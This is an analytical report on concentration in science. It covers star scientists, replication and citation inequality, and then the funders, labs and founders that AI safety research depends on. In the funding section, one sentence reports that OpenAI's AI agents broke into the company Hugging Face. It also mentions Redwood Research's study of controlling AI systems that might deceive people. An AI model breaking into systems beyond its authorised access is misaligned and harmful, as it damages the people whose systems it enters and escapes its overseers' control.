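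Among papers by people who had never worked with the star, the number in the most-cited 1 per cent rose by 38 per cent, while the number of little-cited papers did not rise. Most of the growth came from scientists who had worked little or not at all in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on ideas from elsewhere, usually without overturning what researchers in the subfield already believed.

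Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the star scientists had kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on NIH grant review panels in the five years before they died, and another three had edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous scientist. Outsiders' output rose by 13 per cent after the deaths of the more highly cited stars and by about 4 per cent after those of the others.

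A star's collaborators may have had more direct control. In the subfields of highly cited stars, outsiders' output rose by 14 per cent after the star died if few or none of the star's collaborators had sat on NIH panels, but did not clearly rise where more had. This evidence is weaker than the main result because subfields with well-placed collaborators may differ from others in many ways, while a star's death is close to a chance event.

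The newcomers did not publish more papers overall, because their work in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Science may still have gained if the new papers were better than the ones they replaced, but the study can't show whether they were. In an earlier working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". In the published version, they draw no policy conclusions and suggest that gatekeeping may even help a field "in its inception", by giving researchers shared assumptions and methods to build on.

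The results are also hard to apply to a young field because half of the stars were 61 or older when they died, and many had done their most important work long before. The study measures what happened after they died, so it misses any recruits or funding they had attracted when their subfields were new. It shows that an eminent scientist can deter outsiders, but not that the subfield would have been better off if that scientist had never entered it.

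### Many papers from the same few authors

If outsiders stay away, a founder's own circle may be left to check the founder's results. Suppose a team has a 70 per cent chance of being right about whether a drug makes a gene more or less active. If three independent teams all get the same answer, there is about a 93 per cent chance that it is right. If one team publishes three papers that agree but use the same method, the chance may still be only 70 per cent, because any flaw in the method would affect all three.

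*Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) looked for this problem in 2,493 claims about how drugs affect genes, each supported by several papers. It checked whether the claimed direction of each effect matched the results of a large set of automated experiments, and measured how unevenly the papers on each claim were distributed among their authors.

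The odds that a claim replicated were 64 per cent lower in the most centralised communities than in the least centralised. If a claim from the least centralised community had an 80 per cent chance of replicating, one from the most centralised would have about a 59 per cent chance, which is not much better than the roughly 50 per cent chance of guessing the direction correctly. Claims supported by many papers from a highly centralised community were about as likely to replicate as claims supported by a single paper.

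Pairs of papers that shared an author agreed about the direction 99 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for other pairs. Scientists may be reluctant to contradict themselves, or they may repeat an experiment with the same materials and get the same result.

The study does not show that centralisation caused the failures. A small group may keep working on a claim because it is hard to test, and the automated experiments contain errors. Danchev and colleagues reduced one source of error by using only effects that held across different experimental conditions. Their measure concerns how many papers each author wrote about a claim, not whether the most productive authors were famous.

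In a young field, a founder and former students may be the only people able to repeat an experiment. Among 295 well-supported claims, those first confirmed by a paper that shared an author with the original ended up with much more centralised research communities than the others. This may be because outsiders felt unwelcome, or because the claims interested only a few specialists.

### Are young fields the most concentrated?

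*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that citations become more unequal as fields grow. When electrical engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of the citations. When it produced 100,000, they received 16.7 per cent. This suggests that a young field may be less concentrated than an old one, even though it has few researchers and its first papers have a head start.

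The leading papers also became harder to displace as subjects grew. Chu and Evans compared the order of each subject's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next, using a correlation that equals 1 if the order stays the same and is near 0 if the orders are unrelated. They estimated a correlation of 0.25 for a subject with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. They argue that readers faced with too many papers make sense of new work by relating it to papers they already know, so authors have to cite the well-known papers to get published and read.

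The share of citations going to a field's top papers can mislead, however, when fields differ in size. If the number of papers competing for citations grows in step with the number published, the top 1 per cent of a field contains as many papers as the top 0.1 per cent of one ten times larger. In electrical engineering, the same number of top papers received 8.6 per cent of the citations when the field was small and 5.7 per cent when it was ten times larger. The smaller field therefore depended more on its leading papers, number for number, even though its citations were more equal by the usual measure. But new papers also displace the leading ones more easily in small fields.

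Small fields are not always young, and Chu and Evans tried to separate the effects of size and age in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. Within the same subject, a tenfold increase in papers raised the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing did. At that rate, growth from 1,000 to 100,000 papers would raise it by only 0.18, far less than the gap between 0.25 and 0.74. Much of that gap may therefore come from the passage of time or from other differences between subjects.

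Leading papers are harder to displace in larger and older fields, so a small, young field should be the most open to change. Chu and Evans acknowledge that new fields may explore several directions before settling on one that works, and that this could explain part of their result. *Phylomemetic Patterns in Science Evolution* (Chavalarias and Cointet, 2013) describes a similar life cycle, in which fields become more cohesive after they emerge.

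These findings come from whole subjects such as electrical engineering, which contain many specialities of different ages. A new speciality with fifty researchers might behave differently. Citations also don't show who controls funding, and a field whose leading papers change every year could still have only one funder.

### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

Early molecular biology had one dominant funder, the Rockefeller Foundation, and historians disagree about how much it influenced the field's direction. The foundation set up a natural sciences division in 1928. Warren Weaver, a mathematician who ran the division from 1932, prioritized applying the methods of physics and chemistry to biology. The foundation supported the use of isotopes, X-ray crystallography (which reveals how the atoms in a crystal are arranged) and ultracentrifuges (which separate molecules by spinning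 them at great speed). In 1938, Weaver coined the term "molecular biology" for this kind of research.

Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation establishes molecular biology* credits the foundation with "almost singlehandedly rooting this new field of science". The Roundtable is an association of donors with an interest in such stories, but many historians have also given the foundation a central role. Kay's *Molecules, Cells, and Life* cites several contributions to the debate over that role, including Robert Kohler's work on the foundation's management of science and a 1982 reappraisal by Pnina Abir-Am.

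Weaver and his colleagues arguably had a strong influence because they chose which problems to support. American scientists in the 1930s had few other sources of research money, so a biologist who wanted a grant had good reason to take up a problem that interested Weaver. The equipment was also expensive, and the foundation helped decide who could do the new kind of research by choosing who got it.

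Abir-Am accepts that the foundation sped up the study of life at the molecular level, but she denies that it directly gave molecular biology its identity as a discipline. An ultracentrifuge makes some experiments possible without determining which questions a biologist will use it to answer. Weaver's name for the field isn't proof that the foundation gave it that identity either, since a funder can group grants under one name before the recipients think of themselves as colleagues.

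The dispute is partly about who defined molecular biology's important questions, and when. If molecular biologists set out to solve problems that Weaver and his colleagues had already defined, the foundation was central to the field's direction. But if researchers worked out the important questions later, while using the new techniques, the foundation may have affected the field's speed much more than its direction.

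To settle this, historians would need to know whether scientists changed their questions after receiving Rockefeller money, and what happened to similar scientists whom the foundation rejected. Jin and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Myers, which found that funding has only a weak effect on whether scientists change direction. Weaver may have had more influence than a modern funder because his applicants had fewer alternatives. But he was not an eminent biologist with theories of his own to defend, so outsiders had less reason to fear challenging him than challenging the stars in the study of scientists' deaths. It is therefore easier to argue that his money sped up molecular biology than that it determined what molecular biologists studied.

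## How concentrated AI safety's papers and citations are

Collections of AI safety papers range from 200 to about 45,000 papers because researchers define the field very differently. The definition can also change which organisation appears to lead the field, and whether the best-known papers seem to hold a modest share of the citations or most of them.

### Where the field ends

| Collection | Years | AI safety papers |
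|---|---|---|
| Influential papers, chosen by hand | 2015–2025 | 200 |
| Database entries containing "AI safety" or "safe AI" | 1995–June 2025 | 608 |
| Generative AI papers from 11 institutions | 2020–March 2025 | 1,178 |
| Papers at three machine learning conferences | 2019–mid-2026 | 2,328 |
| Papers at 12 AI and language conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,874, plus 609 that mix safety and ethics |
| English-language articles under a very broad definition | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 |

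The largest figure comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research project at Georgetown University. ETO trained a machine learning model to find articles on AI safety, security and related concerns. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, it reports that these articles make up about 2 per cent of all AI research, and warns that the model sometimes picks up irrelevant ones.

In *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) instead searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for two phrases. Their 608 results leave out AI safety papers that use neither phrase in their title, abstract or keywords, yet the 20 most cited results include a review of methods for monitoring aircraft batteries.

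A longer list of keywords finds more relevant papers but also more irrelevant ones. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. In a test on 225 papers, the safety terms caught 91 per cent of the safety papers but wrongly flagged 41 per cent of the others, since the list included words as general as "testing" and "validation". Roytburg and Miller therefore had a language model check the 11,831 matches, and it rejected nearly half of them. Human annotators also rejected many keyword matches for *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026). They read 790 language-processing papers that had matched keywords about alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, and judged that only 497 were about it.

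Counting only conference papers gives a clearer boundary, but the total depends on which conferences are included. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 1,282 safety papers in 2025, while using a language model to classify every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS gives 744. The two counts agree much more closely on safety's share of accepted papers, which rose from 0.5–0.7 per cent in 2020 to 6.1–6.4 per cent in 2025, so the field's rapid growth is much more certain than its size.

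Conferences also miss work that appears only in preprints, company reports or forum posts. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) observed in *AI safety* that researchers often published interesting ideas only in preprints, blogs or blog comments. Some organisations, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had decided not to publish most of their work.

Researchers can include such work by collecting everything from a list of known organisations. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) adds papers from 35 laboratories and some individual authors to an existing collection. This method is useful for studying what those laboratories work on, but it can't show how much the field depends on them, because a few organisations will seem to dominate AI safety if researchers define it partly as whatever those organisations publish.

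### Who writes the conference papers

The three-conference data avoid this problem because the language model classified each paper from its title and abstract, without a list of organisations. A later check searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for known safety organisations, programmes and funders. It found at least one in about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text was available.

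In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a connection to a known safety organisation, compared with 150 of 954 (16 per cent) in the first part of 2026. Nine papers are too few for a reliable percentage, but judging by the totals, about a third of the papers before 2026 had a connection. Known safety organisations are publishing more, but researchers outside them account for most of the growth.

Some of the fall may be due to the method. A fixed list can miss new organisations, and the check missed an estimated 10 per cent of affiliations. The 2026 figure also leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. Any paper whose abstract fits the description counts as safety research, even if its authors have no particular interest in preventing serious harm from advanced AI.

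Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. When each paper counts only for the organisation that led it, MATS comes first with 48, followed by Mila (a research institute in Montreal) with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Mila's figure is probably too high, because the check credited universities and nonprofits with leading papers more readily than it did companies.

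No single organisation appears to dominate by these counts. Google DeepMind's 107 papers are less than 5 per cent of the total. But they are about 18 per cent of the 600 papers with a known connection, so the field looks far more concentrated if it is defined as only those 600.

The leading institutions also change from one collection to another. In the Scopus results, the universities of Louisville and Oxford come first with 25 papers each. Roman Yampolskiy, the most prolific author, works at Louisville and also has 25 papers, so he may have written or co-written all of Louisville's. Anthropic and OpenAI are not among the top 20 institutions. Under ETO's broad definition, Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford are at the top.

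ETO also reports that 30 per cent of its AI safety articles had authors at American organisations, rising to 44 per cent among the most cited tenth of each year's articles. For Chinese organisations, the figures were 12 and 18 per cent. An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, put the American figures at 40 and 58 per cent. One more year of articles is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Changes in the data or the model probably account for part of it, so differences of a few percentage points between countries may not be meaningful.

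### Funders in the acknowledgements

Authors usually thank the organisations that paid for their research, so acknowledgements give some idea of who funds a field. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the three-conference safety papers. The next most common philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund with 10 and the Future of Life Institute with 8. If these were the only three funders, the effective number of funders would be about 1.3.

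The 120 papers that list Open Philanthropy as a funder are only about 5 per cent of the safety papers at these conferences. It is the dominant specialist philanthropic funder, but most of the papers list no funder of that kind. Universities, governments or companies presumably support many authors.

Acknowledgements probably understate Open Philanthropy's role. The search covered only the first part of each acknowledgements section, and authors may thank a training programme without naming the foundation that funds it. Counting papers also gives a small travel grant the same weight as several years of salary, so it can't replace grant totals.

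Acknowledgements can also reveal company funding. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) uses them to study AI research as a whole and finds that papers funded by large technology companies are more cited and more insular. Acknowledgements reveal less about research inside AI companies, because employees have little reason to list their employer as a funder.

### Who connects the researchers

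The 200 influential papers in the smallest collection have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions, and co-authorship connects over 95 per cent of the authors in a single network. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contributed the most papers, but elite universities were more central in the network of institutions, which suggests that the companies work more on their own.

Authors who listed different affiliations on different papers made up less than 10 per cent of all authors but over 60 per cent of the best-placed connectors, people who lie on many of the shortest paths between others. These authors may well carry ideas between companies and universities, but the high share is partly a result of how the two groups are defined. Someone with only one paper in the collection can't have different affiliations on different papers, and can't link two people who aren't already linked, because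 all of their co-authors wrote that paper together. Both groups therefore include only people with at least two papers, so the groups were likely to overlap anyway.

The collection was also meant to represent what specialists consider the field's most important work, and its compilers drew on experts' reading lists, so it probably overrepresents famous authors. MATS alone has contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the collection contains.

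Roytburg and Miller studied a larger network of 4,564 authors, each with at least two papers on AI safety or AI ethics. AI ethics here means research on matters such as bias, fairness and accountability. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors linking each safety researcher to each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0 per cent of these chains.

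That sounds like extreme dependence on a few people, but it needs a comparison. In any network where some people have far more co-authors than others, many of the shortest paths will run through them. Roytburg and Miller therefore repeated the calculation on two kinds of randomised network:

| Network | Paths through the top 1% | Paths through the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Real network | 58.0% | 88.1% |
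| Same links, with "safety" and "ethics" labels shuffled | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Same number of co-authors each, with links shuffled | 38.3% | 77.0% |

Shuffling the links shows that unequal numbers of co-authors alone would produce 38.3 per cent. The actual pattern of collaboration adds about 15 points, even when the labels are meaningless (second row). Only the remaining 5 points depend on which authors work on safety and which on ethics. That difference is statistically significant, but most of the 58 per cent does not come from a divide between the two fields.

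Roytburg and Miller's figures don't support their further argument that the links between the fields are unusually fragile. They argue this because the top authors' share of the paths falls sharply when the best-connected people are removed. But after they removed 200 authors, the top 5 per cent still lay on 50.8 per cent of the paths in the real network, compared with 47.5 per cent with shuffled labels and 18.3 per cent with shuffled links.

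Their evidence that the two fields are separate is better. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, against the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels were random. But neither result measures concentration within AI safety, because a few people could connect the field to AI ethics while hundreds of others shared AI safety's papers and citations fairly evenly.

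### Citations to companies and universities

Companies look more dominant in citations than in papers. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five AI companies with six leading American universities. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided its citations in proportion to the number of authors from each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the universities, but only Google DeepMind had more papers than any of them.

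Strauss and colleagues chose 11 institutions in advance and give exact totals for their generative AI research as a whole. Google DeepMind had 19 per cent of the papers but 35 per cent of the citations. The effective number of institutions is about 7.6 for papers and 5.9 for citations.

They counted nearly all the research that Anthropic and OpenAI published on their websites, but included university papers only if the title or abstract contained a term such as "language model". They could therefore have missed university research on the safety of other kinds of AI. On the other hand, their data lack an OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total for generative AI from about 17,700 to over 30,000.

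### The missing Gini coefficient

Nobody seems to have published a Gini coefficient or a top share for citations to AI safety papers. The tables from Azmi and colleagues allow a rough calculation for their 608 documents, which had 3,971 citations. The six most cited documents, about 1 per cent of the total, had 544 citations, or 14 per cent. The top 20 had 33 per cent.

For a large collection, it is easiest to calculate the Gini coefficient from cumulative shares, with the papers ranked from least to most cited. If F is the cumulative share of papers and L the cumulative share of citations, then

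G = 1 − Σ (F_i − F_(i−1)) × (L_i + L_(i−1))

This requires every paper's citation count, which Azmi and colleagues don't give. But they report a *g-index* of 46, which means that the 46 most cited papers had at least 46², or 2,116, citations. The other 562 papers, 92.4 per cent of the total, therefore had at most 46.7 per cent of the citations. Adding the known total for the top 20 and assuming that citations were equal within each group gives

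G = 1 − (0.924 × 0.467 + 0.043 × 1.136 + 0.033 × 1.669) ≈ 0.46

The true coefficient must be at least this high, and is probably much higher, since citations within each group were not equal.

The Scopus results omit some of AI safety's best-known work, so even an exact figure would be a poor measure of concentration in the field. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 preprint that set out much of the technical agenda, has about 5,000 citations on Google Scholar, more than all 608 documents in the Scopus results combined. Adding it would raise the top 1 per cent's share of citations from 14 to about 61 per cent. This exaggerates the change, because Google Scholar counts citations more generously than Scopus, but omitting a single paper clearly affects the result more than the choice of formula does.

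### Comparison with research on AI bias

*Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar analysis of 692 papers on bias in AI systems. The papers had 93.5 citations on average, but the median was only 9, so the less cited half had at most 5 per cent of all citations. The three most cited papers had about 22 per cent. In the Scopus results for AI safety, the top three had only 7 per cent, but because papers are missing from those results, this does not show that AI safety is less concentrated.

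Research on AI bias appears to be more American than research on AI safety. About 56 per cent of AI bias papers had an author in the United States, compared with 30 per cent of ETO's AI safety articles and 37 per cent of the Scopus documents. Companies play a similar part in the two fields. In general fairness research, Google's share among the leading institutions was 18.6 per cent when Shrestha and colleagues counted all authors, but 9.6 per cent when they counted only first authors. Google DeepMind likewise contributed to far more safety papers at the three conferences than it led.

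For institutions, Shrestha and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.59 when counting all authors and 0.39 when counting first authors. They conclude that leadership is more widely shared than participation. Part of the difference may arise because the 369 institutions with a first author averaged fewer than two papers each, which leaves less room for inequality.

### What a better measurement would need

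A useful study of AI safety would apply several field boundaries to the same data, including one that takes in preprints and forum posts, and report how much the results change. It would also measure each year separately, because older papers have had longer to gather citations and pooling years makes repeated success look like greater inequality. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found this pooling effect in research on AI-assisted mathematics, where the Gini coefficient for authors' output was 0.449 over the whole period but lower in nearly every individual month. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) calculates a separate citation coefficient for each year of AI research, and the same method would work for AI safety.

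The study should also add up citations by author and institution, because inequality between papers is weak evidence that the field depends on particular people. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, measured how unequally citations were spread across the papers of each of 15 Nobel laureates and found an average Gini coefficient of 0.81. The top 1 per cent of the papers had 30 per cent of the citations. Differences in fame between authors can't explain inequality among papers by the same laureate, so a coefficient of 0.8 for AI safety papers would not by itself show that readers favour famous names.

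## AI safety's dependence on a few funders, labs and founders

Grant totals are a better measure than acknowledgements of how much a field relies on its largest funder. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) is the specialist funder acknowledged most often in AI safety papers, and it gave about 72 per cent of the money that the main specialist funders reported for 2025.

AI safety also depends on the AI companies, or labs, that employ many of its researchers, and on the people who founded its organisations. One of these dependences can change without the others. For example, a researcher at Anthropic does not need a grant, and a nonprofit with five donors may still be at risk if all five made their money from the same company's shares.

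### One large funder

The figures below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list that the online grant-making platform Manifund updates regularly. The shares and effective numbers are calculated from those figures.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
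| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |
| Effective number of funders | 1.8 | 3.0 |

Coefficient's giving more than doubles between the two years, but its share falls because the other funders' combined giving grows more than fivefold. Manifund's database lists over 800 AI safety funders, but most are so small that including them would hardly change the effective number of funders.

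Manifund describes many of the figures as best guesses, and the 2026 column is mostly plans. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November 2026. Without the foundation's $250 million, Coefficient's 2026 share would be 62 per cent and the effective number 2.4. Coefficient's 2025 share depends less on which figures are used. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million, which would lower its share only to 69 per cent.

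The list leaves out government programmes, companies' spending on their own research and some smaller foundations. It also counts some money twice, because Coefficient supports organisations such as BlueDot Impact that make grants themselves. The double counting inflates the total, so Coefficient's share looks slightly too small.

Some of the new money comes from an existing funder. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from Coefficient, estimates that Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, will provide about $1 billion for AI grants in 2026. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. The rest came from Jaan Tallinn, who had been SFF's only funder. Without Moskovitz, SFF would have given about as much as in 2025.

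Adding Moskovitz's contributions to SFF and Lightcone Commons to Coefficient's total raises the share only to about 56 per cent. But he doesn't choose these grants alone. SFF relies on twelve part-time recommenders and Lightcone Commons on fifteen evaluators, while a typical Coefficient grant needs approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. An applicant whom Coefficient has turned down can therefore apply to SFF or Lightcone Commons and still receive Moskovitz's money. This protects the field against a grantmaker's mistake, but not against Moskovitz losing his fortune or his interest in AI safety.

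The people who judge grant proposals also overlap. Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund, one of the five smaller funders, and evaluates proposals for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and advises Schmidt Sciences, another of the five.

### Could another funder take over?

One test of dependence is whether other funders could replace a grantee's largest funder if it left. AI safety as a whole does poorly on this test. If Coefficient had withdrawn in 2025, the other funders would have had to give 3.6 times as much to keep total funding the same. In 2026, they would have to give 2.2 times as much.

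The largest grantees would find it even harder to replace a funder. Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might be trying to deceive people. That is about $35 million a year, as much as SFF gave to all its grantees in 2025. Longview and the OpenAI Foundation could afford it. But Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and if the OpenAI Foundation funded Redwood, people would almost certainly doubt the independence of another such investigation. Astralis focuses on Asia and Europe, and Macroscopic on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them, so neither is an obvious replacement.

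Having several funders protects an organization from the loss of one only if the others can replace its money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and two others as the principal supporters of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. If one of the five had given $25 million of the $30 million and then withdrew, the other four would have to give six times as much as before to make up the loss. If each had given $6 million, the remaining four would have to give only a quarter more.

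Individual researchers have lost one of their alternative sources of funding. The Long-Term Future Fund made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024, but only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million. BlueDot has become a much bigger source of small grants, having made 1,276 worth $9.15 million by November 2026. It also took over Coefficient's programme for people moving into AI safety, with a grant from Coefficient. If Brandt wants to leave chemistry for AI safety, Coefficient will now send her to BlueDot, so she no longer has a separate chance of funding from each.

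### Labs as employers and funders

Companies may spend more on AI safety than most of the funders in the table. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Anthropic has 5,300 employees. If one in twenty worked on safety, at $1 million a year each including computing power, Anthropic would spend $265 million a year, more than any funder in the table except Coefficient. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind each spent the same, Coefficient's share of the enlarged total would fall to 38 per cent and the effective number would rise to about 5.

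The field would look more diverse, but Redwood would be no better off, since it can't apply for a company's internal budget. Researchers who want that money have to work for the company, which then decides what they study and publish. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company does safety research itself because the work has commercial as well as public value. The commercial value gives Anthropic more reason to keep paying for safety research that improves its products than for research that might show it should not sell them.

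Company employees write only a small share of the field's conference papers, but the companies also pay for research by outsiders. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million run by the British government's AI Security Institute. Manifund could not find how much each backer gave. Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the British research agency ARIA and others have together offered up to $10 million for work on the safety of interacting AI systems. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years. Some of this support may not last. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, appears to be winding down the safety fund of more than $10 million that it set up in 2023.

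Governments could fund researchers independently of both Coefficient and the companies, but the programmes open to outsiders are still small. Even if the Alignment Project spent all its money in one year, it would give only about 4 per cent of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026. Part of that money also comes from the companies whose models its researchers may study. In the United States, AI Forge, a programme of the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million.

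### Anthropic's shares and pledges

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three ways some of this wealth could reach charities.

Anthropic has put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged shares worth an estimated $23 billion, and the company will add one to three shares for each one pledged. The seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. The founders' promises are the least certain, since the company describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

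Most Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell all of theirs. The Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for spending. It is a limited liability company owned by Anthropic, so unlike a foundation it doesn't have to pay out a minimum each year or file public tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, says in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that this leaves decisions with the company and makes transparency voluntary. Anthropic has said it will report on the fund's activities.

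Anthropic's fund, its employees' pledges and the company's matching shares were together worth about $144 billion on 23 November. None of this money is reserved for AI safety, and Anthropic's main example of how it might use the fund is helping workers whose jobs AI has affected. But even a small part could transform the field. A tenth of the total, spent over ten years, would be $1.44 billion a year, more than Coefficient expects to give in 2026.

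Whether such a windfall would make AI safety less dependent on a few funders depends on how independent the new donors are of one another. Suppose a hundred Anthropic employees and founders each gave $14.4 million a year, and everyone else gave what the table shows for 2026. The effective number of funders would rise from 3.0 to 9.4 if the new donors were counted separately, but only to 3.4 if they were counted as a single funder.

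There is a good case for counting donors who work for the same company as one funder when assessing financial risk, because their wealth rises and falls together. The estimate for the fund, pledges and matches fell from $156 billion to $144 billion in four days. The case is weaker for judgement, since they can disagree about which research to support, and some may even want to fund criticism of their employer.

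### Paying for one's own critics

An organisation that evaluates Anthropic's models and depends on donated Anthropic shares has a conflict of interest, even if no donor complains. If it expects $20 million in shares and finds a flaw whose disclosure would lower their price by 10 per cent, publishing the finding would cost it $2 million. If publication also offended the donors, it might lose all $20 million. Selling shares as soon as they arrive would protect it from the fall in price, but not from the donors' displeasure.

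*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of leading AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Its main example is Redwood, because Coefficient Giving funds it and Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. However, Redwood's current grants are weak evidence for this. They come mainly from a fortune made at Facebook, and Coefficient could probably have funded them even if neither Anthropic nor OpenAI ever went public. The argument applies better to organisations that expand in anticipation of the new money. Coefficient says it is enlarging the field now partly so that organisations will be ready to use such funds.

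Moskovitz's money is also partly tied to Anthropic. He and Tuna were early investors, and in 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit they haven't named publicly. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites a Forbes estimate that the stake was at most 0.8 per cent of the company, which would be worth about $12 billion at the price of the initial sale. Moskovitz says the couple get no personal benefit from it. That addresses the suspicion that they want to enrich themselves, but a philanthropist who hopes to give away more money still has a reason to want the shares to rise.

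Protos also reports, but did not check, a blogger's allegation that this stake compromises METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, including Anthropic's. For the allegation to be true, Anthropic shares would have to be paying for METR's work, and the money would have to have influenced its findings. Berger says that the shares did not go to Coefficient, and METR says that it refuses money from AI companies, although they let it use their models for free for testing. Comparing reports on the same model by evaluators with and without money from AI wealth would give better evidence of bias than the funding alone, though differences in their methods could also explain a gap.

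Some funders have tried to limit these conflicts. Coefficient and Good Ventures announced in October 2026 that when they invest in AI companies, they will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither profits if those companies do well. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. It draws on more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and expects to distribute about $100 million in 2026, roughly a tenth of Coefficient's scale.

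### The same founders in several places

The people who started AI safety's main organisations are closely connected. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, whose co-founder Wojciech Zaremba now leads the OpenAI Foundation's work on AI safety. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Coefficient grew out of GiveWell's partnership with Good Ventures. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an evaluator at Lightcone Commons, which Tallinn and Moskovitz both fund.

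The connections exist partly because the field used to be small. If only a few dozen people worked on a subject when its first organisations began, the same names will appear in many of them, whether or not anyone kept others out. Newcomers have also started organisations. The German technology investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million to AI safety over three to seven years through a foundation he set up with his sister in 2023.

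Founders can nevertheless keep their power however many people join later. World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* reports that Anthropic's seven founders jointly control 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to shareholders. A founder keeps a say in how those votes are cast even after giving away 98 per cent of their ordinary shares. The founders could therefore fulfil their charitable pledges without giving up control of the company, which employs safety researchers and decides which outsiders may examine its models.

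### Cumulative advantage or only concentration

Coefficient's dominance is mostly a case of concentration, because its money came from one couple's fortune and not from the success of its earlier grants. Its record may now be attracting other donors. It directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. However, that figure covers all its causes, and Coefficient's share of AI safety funding is falling.

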